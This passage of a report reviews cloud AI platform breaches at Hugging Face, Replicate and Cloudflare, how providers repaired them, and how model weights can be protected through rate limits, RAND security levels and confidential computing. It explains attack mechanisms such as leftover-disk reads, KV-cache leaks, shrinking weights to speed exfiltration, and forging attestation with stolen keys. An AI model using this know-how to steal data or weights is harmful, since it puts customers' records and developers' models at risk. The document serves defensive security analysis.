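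After revoking the tokens to deal with the immediate danger, Hugging Face made lasting changes to how it handled credentials. It removed tokens that belonged to a whole organisation, which made it easier to trace who had done what. It made new tokens *fine-grained* by default, so that customers can limit what each one may do, and planned to retire the older, broader kind. It also improved its detection of leaked tokens and began protecting Spaces secrets with a *key management service*, which controls the keys for encrypting stored data.

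These changes made a theft less damaging, but an attacker who breaks into a running application can still read the passwords it uses.

In December 2023, researchers reported several flaws in Gradio, Hugging Face's software for building web pages around models, and showed that the flaws could expose secrets stored in Spaces. Hugging Face soon repaired Gradio. However, the researchers' article on Security Boulevard, *Exploiting File Read Vulnerabilities in Gradio to Steal Secrets from Hugging Face* (2024), reports that, to their surprise, the flaws remained exploitable on Spaces until shortly before they wrote it. This is probably because each application keeps the version of Gradio its developer installed, so repairing the library doesn't repair applications that are already running.

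The researchers don't claim that the May intruder used these flaws, and in its notice, as Kovacs quotes it, Hugging Face doesn't explain how the intruder got in, so it is unclear whether this was a cross-tenant break. The intruder would have needed a weakness in the separation between customers to reach the platform's store of all customers' secrets, but not to attack faulty applications one after another.

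Hugging Face has since passed much of its hosted inference to outside companies. A model that runs on another company's machines can't be used to attack Hugging Face's clusters the way Wiz did. But the customer now depends on that company to keep tenants apart, and may know little about how it does so.

### Replicate under Cloudflare

Cloudflare agreed to buy Replicate in November 2025 and planned to move the platform to its own infrastructure. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the move should make Replicate faster and more reliable, but didn't mention isolation. Cloudflare said it would bring Replicate's catalogue of more than 50,000 models to its Workers AI service, and that customers could still choose Replicate's more flexible environment. It also planned to let customers run their own models on Workers AI using Cog.

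A year later, Replicate was still at least partly separate. On 13 November 2026, Cloudflare (2026) listed it as its own service on a status page about a fault in the registry where Replicate customers publish models. Cloudflare didn't give the cause, and there is no reason to assume it was a security problem. The page also doesn't show whose machines ran customers' models by then.

If those models move, they will depend on Cloudflare's isolation. Cloudflare had two cross-tenant leaks in autumn 2026, though neither is known to have affected Replicate's customers.

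One flaw was in Cloudflare Containers, which runs customers' programs on shared servers. Cloudflare (2026) attributes it to leftover disk data from earlier workloads. The servers gave out disk space in 64-kilobyte blocks, according to The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Fixes Flaw That Let One Container Read Another Customer's Leftover Disk* (2026). When a customer deleted a container, its blocks went back into a shared pool. The storage software normally wipes a block before reusing it, but Cloudflare had turned this off. A new container that wrote to only part of a block could therefore read the previous customer's data in the rest.

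Researchers at the security company Accomplish found leftover material in 18 of 24 attempts. It included complete databases and, by their account, browser profiles and credential files. An attacker could not choose whose data to read, and the researchers didn't show a way to change another customer's live data. They say their programs reported only counts and format checks, not file contents.

Cloudflare first turned wiping back on, and on 14 September the researchers confirmed that their method no longer worked. Old data remained on disks already in use and in stored copies of container images, where a new container could still have read it, so Cloudflare replaced every running container's disk and cleared the stored copies, finishing on 19 September. The repair was thorough but kept the existing design, in which customers take turns using the same disks. Giving each container its own encryption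 key, as PEACH recommends for each tenant, would have made leftover data unreadable even with wiping turned off.

The other leak affected GLM-5.3, a language model on Workers AI, and customers could receive someone else's text without running any code. *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how 155 answers came to include text from other customers' requests between 27 August and 9 September.

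A language model stores its intermediate results for a prompt in a *KV cache* so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new word of the answer. Cloudflare used one group of GPUs to process prompts and another to generate answers, and copied the cache between them. Cloudflare didn't wipe the cache between requests, because new data would overwrite the old. Skipping the wipe is common and saves time.

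The model accepted prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the cache on the GPUs that read them had room for only 681,280. Cloudflare knew about the mismatch before launch but assumed that SGLang, the open-source software running the model, would reject any prompt that didn't fit. A fault in SGLang let some through, and the model apparently then read parts of the cache that still held other customers' data. All 155 answers were to prompts longer than the cache could hold.

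Both leaks happened because Cloudflare reused storage without wiping it. Stronger isolation between customers running at the same time would not have prevented them, because the data came from customers who had already finished. Replicate's customers therefore have reason to ask how Cloudflare clears disks and GPU memory between tenants, as well as what kind of container it uses.

### What outsiders have confirmed

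The table compares the repairs. "Not described" shows where the accounts of a repair stop, and the provider may have done more.

| Provider | Weakness | Immediate fix | Structural change | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, April 2024 | Pods could use the node's identity, and builds could overwrite shared images | Company says it resolved all related issues | Segmented the areas where models run, design not described | Gu and colleagues found no known isolation failures between applications in 2026 |
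| Hugging Face, May 2024 | Intruder's route not described | Revoked tokens and notified users | New controls on tokens and stored secrets | Outside investigators hired, findings not described |
| Replicate, January 2024 | Model could hijack a connection to the shared queue | Encrypted traffic and removed network privileges | Not described | A later escape showed that the central queue and its password remained |
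| Replicate, after the container escape | Node held the queue's password | Worked with Wiz on a fix | Not described | Not described |
| SAP | Filter could be bypassed, and services behind it needed no login | First fix and new secrets in February, all fixes by May | Not described | Wiz defeated the first fix, no retest of the final ones described |
| DigitalOcean | Node held powerful cluster credentials | Worked with Wiz on a fix | Not described | Not described |
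| Cloudflare Containers | New containers could read old disk data | Turned wiping back on, then cleared disks and stored images | Not described | Researchers confirmed that their method had stopped working |

The statements that no customer data was compromised at Replicate and SAP need the same scrutiny, because they come from Wiz. Wiz knows what its own researchers did, but it would have needed the provider's logs or assurance to know whether someone else had found Tiller first.

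Replicate reported finding no evidence of exploitation, but this attack would have been easy to miss. Wiz sent its forged commands over a connection that Replicate's own software had opened, so a list of logins would have looked normal. A record of the commands might have revealed an intruder, but it is unclear from the summary of Stenning's post which records Replicate checked.

Cloudflare gave more detail about its search for earlier attacks on Containers. It reproduced the attack, identified the traces it left in disk activity records, then searched the records it had kept and found only authorised tests. This is much better evidence than an assurance alone, but Cloudflare didn't say how far back the records went or when it had turned wiping off. Someone could have read old data before the records began, or used a method that left different traces.

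Providers have some good reasons not to publish their designs. A detailed description can help attackers, and a company may not want to announce that its old design was unsafe. SAP may have rebuilt much of AI Core's internal network in those eleven weeks without telling anybody, but customers can't distinguish SAP from a provider that only added one more rule to the filter.

Providers could settle some of this without publishing their designs by letting the original researchers test the repairs. SAP's case is the best argument for such retests, because Wiz showed in less than two weeks that the first repair had failed. Without that retest, SAP might have closed the case in February.

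## What these breaks mean for storing valuable model weights on shared platforms

Customers can rarely check a provider's repairs, but they still have to decide what to keep on its machines. A clinic with its own fine-tuned model might lose only a small file of extra weights in a theft. A company that rents computing power for a large model whose weights it doesn't publish could lose its most valuable asset. A government department or hospital may care more about the records it gives the model than about the weights.

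### Weights are readable while a model runs

Encrypting stored weights protects them from someone who copies the disk without the key. But a GPU needs unencrypted weights, so the machine has to decrypt them into memory before the model can answer a request. They normally stay readable there until the machine unloads the model. Anyone who controls the host can copy them from memory, or take the key when the loading software uses it.

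Asad and Grunseid (2026) warn in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the host's own software, another tenant with enough privileges, or someone with physical access could read prompts and answers as well as model weights.

In the published breaks, researchers found credentials and stored files, as when Unit 42 copied fine-tuned models on Vertex AI. They don't report copying another customer's weights from memory. Owners therefore have to protect every stored copy of their weights as well as the running model.

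### How quickly a thief could copy a model

Copying one terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 2.2 hours. A 100-megabyte adapter takes 0.8 seconds over the same connection.

The table also includes two much lower limits on outgoing traffic. Both are examples from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024).

| Outgoing limit | One-terabyte model | 100-megabyte adapter |
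|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 0.8 seconds |
| 5% of the large model's size per year | 20 years | 17.5 hours |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 285 years | 10 days |

A limit on outbound data rates that makes stealing the large model hopeless would still let a thief take the adapter within days. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* announced preliminary limits of this kind in May 2025 for the systems that hold its weights. Slowing a theft to hours or years gives the company's security systems time to block an unusually large flow of data. Without a limit, an adapter would be gone before anyone could react.

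A thief may not need the whole terabyte. RAND notes that models still work fairly well with only 4 bits per weight. If the original used 16, the 4-bit version would be a quarter of the size, and the thief could copy it in 33 minutes. RAND therefore advises setting limits as though the model were at most a tenth of its actual size.

Such limits also restrict the model's answers. An allowance of 5% of a terabyte per year is about 1.6 kilobytes per second, or roughly 400 tokens of text per second shared among all users. That might be enough for a research team but not for a popular chatbot. The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly over whether limits on output were useful and affordable.

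Limits on outbound data are even harder to apply on a shared machine. The owner can restrict the model's own container, but an intruder who has reached the host can send the weights out through another container. To prevent this, the provider would have to restrict every tenant on the machine, including customers with legitimate reasons to upload and download whole models. An owner who rents the whole machine can set one limit for all data leaving it.

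### RAND's security levels rule out shared machines early

RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable group of attackers.

| Level | Attackers | Where the weights may be |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Mainly standard cloud services |
| SL2 | Opportunistic criminals | Servers with controlled access, including standard cloud services |
| SL3 | Organised criminal groups and insiders | Machines that no other organisation uses |
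| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Isolated machines in a separate room, with hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection, except when serving customers |

A model that shares a machine with other customers can't meet SL3, however quickly the provider installs updates. RAND also suspected that standard cloud services could not meet SL4, though a more specialised service might. These levels rest on expert judgement, not on tests of which measures stop attackers. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Beyond those levels, some thought SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

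RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo) proposes a US national effort to reach it, and a group of security specialists has begun writing a standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a "weight enclave", a protected area inside one building that runs only approved, signed software. Hardware limits how much data can leave the enclave, and the surrounding network has no outside connection.

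Such an enclave excludes other customers' programs. But the draft is mainly for companies that use their models internally to automate AI research, so it doesn't explain how to serve models to the public from an enclave. It also assumes the weights are much larger than the output the company needs, and calls for other protections where they aren't.

Other reports cover more than the finished weights. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends strict access controls for stored checkpoints and isolated management networks. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the idea of security levels to research methods, which can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Limiting outgoing data does little to protect secrets that small, so a developer also has to worry about a break that exposes only its training code.

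From 1 January 2027, Illinois will require large frontier developers to protect their model weights against theft and tampering, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*.

### What frontier developers require of their hosts

Frontier developers already avoid sharing machines when they rent from GPU clouds. Nanos and colleagues report that they rent *bare-metal* clusters, whole physical machines without the provider's virtual machines on top. They also insist on "zero trust", in which every user and program must prove its identity even on the internal network. The provider's staff generally get read-only access, so they can see that a machine is failing but can't change what it runs.

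Whole machines remove the neighbours but not the provider, whose management network or smart network cards may still give somebody a way in.

Anthropic says it uses more than 100 security controls, including requiring two people to approve access to weights and allowing only approved programs to run. Jason Clinton, its deputy security chief, has said these protections also apply in cloud environments, with no exceptions for particular partners, but he declined to discuss specific partnerships.

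Clinton was answering Habryka's argument in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* that executives at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could let a corporate espionage team into the data centres that run Anthropic's models. In its policy, Anthropic promises protection against such teams but excludes "sophisticated" insiders, whom it defines as people with access to systems that process weights. Habryka thought "insiders" could only mean Anthropic's own staff. Another Anthropic employee read the term as including people at partner companies who are authorised to access the weights, and doubted that anyone else with a login on the same machines could easily steal them.

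Habryka guessed that there was about a 6% chance that one of the three companies would consider such a theft worth attempting within a year, and this is probably too high. But the definition matters, because a host's staff can reach the hardware without breaking any barrier between tenants. A developer's contract should specify which of them it trusts.

### What confidential computing protects

*Confidential computing* is meant to let a provider run a model without being able to read it. The processor encrypts the memory of the customer's virtual machine with a key that the provider's software never holds. NVIDIA's version also blocks the host from accessing protected GPU memory and encrypts data moving between the processor and the GPU.

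The owner must still confirm that the machine is in this mode before sending it the key to the weights. *Attestation* is a report, signed by the hardware, that identifies the software the machine loaded when it started. The owner can trace the signature to the chip's manufacturer, and releases the key if the report matches the software they approved. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a proposal to standardise the conditions for releasing keys, though the proposal's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

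Attestation proves which software started, but not that the software is safe. If the clinic had approved a version of Transformers that could run a stranger's code, the report would have correctly confirmed that that version was running. RAND therefore wants the approved software to release only the model's answers, never the weights or their key. Confidential computing also protects only what is inside the virtual machine, so it would not have protected the prompts in Replicate's queue, which was on another system.

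Sources disagree about whether NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs encrypt their own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that they do, unlike the older H100, and Asad and Grunseid also describe Blackwell's memory as encrypted. But Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, say that Blackwell only blocks access to it. In their tests on Blackwell's B300 GPU, arithmetic in confidential mode ran at 99.8% of normal speed, which fits their account but doesn't settle the question. Blocking access is enough to stop another tenant's software, but encryption matters more if someone can tamper with the hardware.

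Blackwell also lets several confidential tenants use separate groups of GPUs on one shared high-speed network. Yin and Wang ran isolated tenants this way, but found that attestation didn't cover the software that sets the network's routes. Each tenant still has to trust the provider to keep the groups apart.

### Costs and known attacks

Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai measured a speed loss of 1–3% when running well-configured models on Blackwell GPUs. With unmodified software the loss was 30–40%, and training on eight GPUs lost 10–13%. Yin and Wang of Phala measured losses of 13–27% when running models on the B300, mostly from single runs. In one of their tests, a scheduling setting recovered 57% of the loss.

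Confidential mode slows models mainly when data moves between the processor and the GPU, because it encrypts each transfer and prevents many of them from overlapping. This is a problem for platforms that save money by swapping idle models in and out. In Yin and Wang's tests, one large model took 287 seconds to load with the standard loader and 8.4 seconds with a redesigned one. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study that also found slower swapping in confidential mode.

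*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's design, describes possible attacks on the processor's protections, its link to the GPU and the GPU itself. Attacks on the GPU typically require both the attacker and the victim to have direct access to it, so an owner who rents whole GPUs avoids most of them. The processor's protections need regular updates to fix flaws, as container software does.

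Physical attacks are a bigger gap, and NVIDIA doesn't claim to stop them. Thiergart and colleagues note that Blackwell's memory isolation depends on the processor's protections. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device attached to a server's memory to extract secret keys, including some that sign attestation reports. With one of these signing keys, an attacker could persuade the owner of the weights that an unprotected machine was safe. The attack requires physical access to the provider's server, which a dishonest technician could have but another tenant wouldn't.

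### Should valuable weights share hardware with strangers?

Frontier developers have good reasons not to store valuable model weights on shared platforms. Flaws in NVIDIA's container toolkit twice gave ordinary customers a way to reach the host machine, and several providers still hadn't fixed the second flaw a year later. A developer with its own machines doesn't have to trust a provider to install an update before another customer exploits the flaw.

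There is also a good case for large providers. RAND thinks small and medium-sized organisations are probably better off relying on big, trusted platforms than building their own protections. Its SL3 benchmark calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of staff, whichever is larger, which the clinic will never have. Large clouds also pay outsiders to find flaws. Google's cloud programme paid about $3.6 million in one year, according to the Atlantic Council, though no system exists for spotting flaws that several clouds share. Even some AI developers still keep weights on researchers' laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

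A frontier developer can act on both arguments by renting whole machines from a large provider. This would prevent another tenant's container escape from reaching the weights, but it would not protect against a stolen storage key or an upload to a squatter's bucket. The developer therefore also needs separate credentials and storage.

A shared platform is a reasonable choice for the clinic if each tenant gets its own virtual machine. The clinic's adapter is worth much less to a thief than a frontier model, but it is too small for traffic limits to protect. The clinic would gain more from using a separate project, giving the platform a key to only the files it needs, and removing patients' letters once training has finished.

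Hospitals and governments with more sensitive records should be stricter. Ten thousand five-kilobyte letters total only 50 megabytes, half the size of the adapter, so a slow connection won't protect them either. Confidential computing is more useful here because it protects prompts as well as weights, and a hospital can combine it with dedicated machines.

Governments may also worry about who can legally compel the provider to hand over data. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from US companies even when it is stored abroad. *Scientific simulation meets AI sovereignty and the CLOUD Act* (Anthony, 2026) reports that a guide to seven large cloud companies found none had an answer to the Act. A government that runs its own machines avoids depending on those companies, but must find and fix flaws like NVIDIAScape itself.
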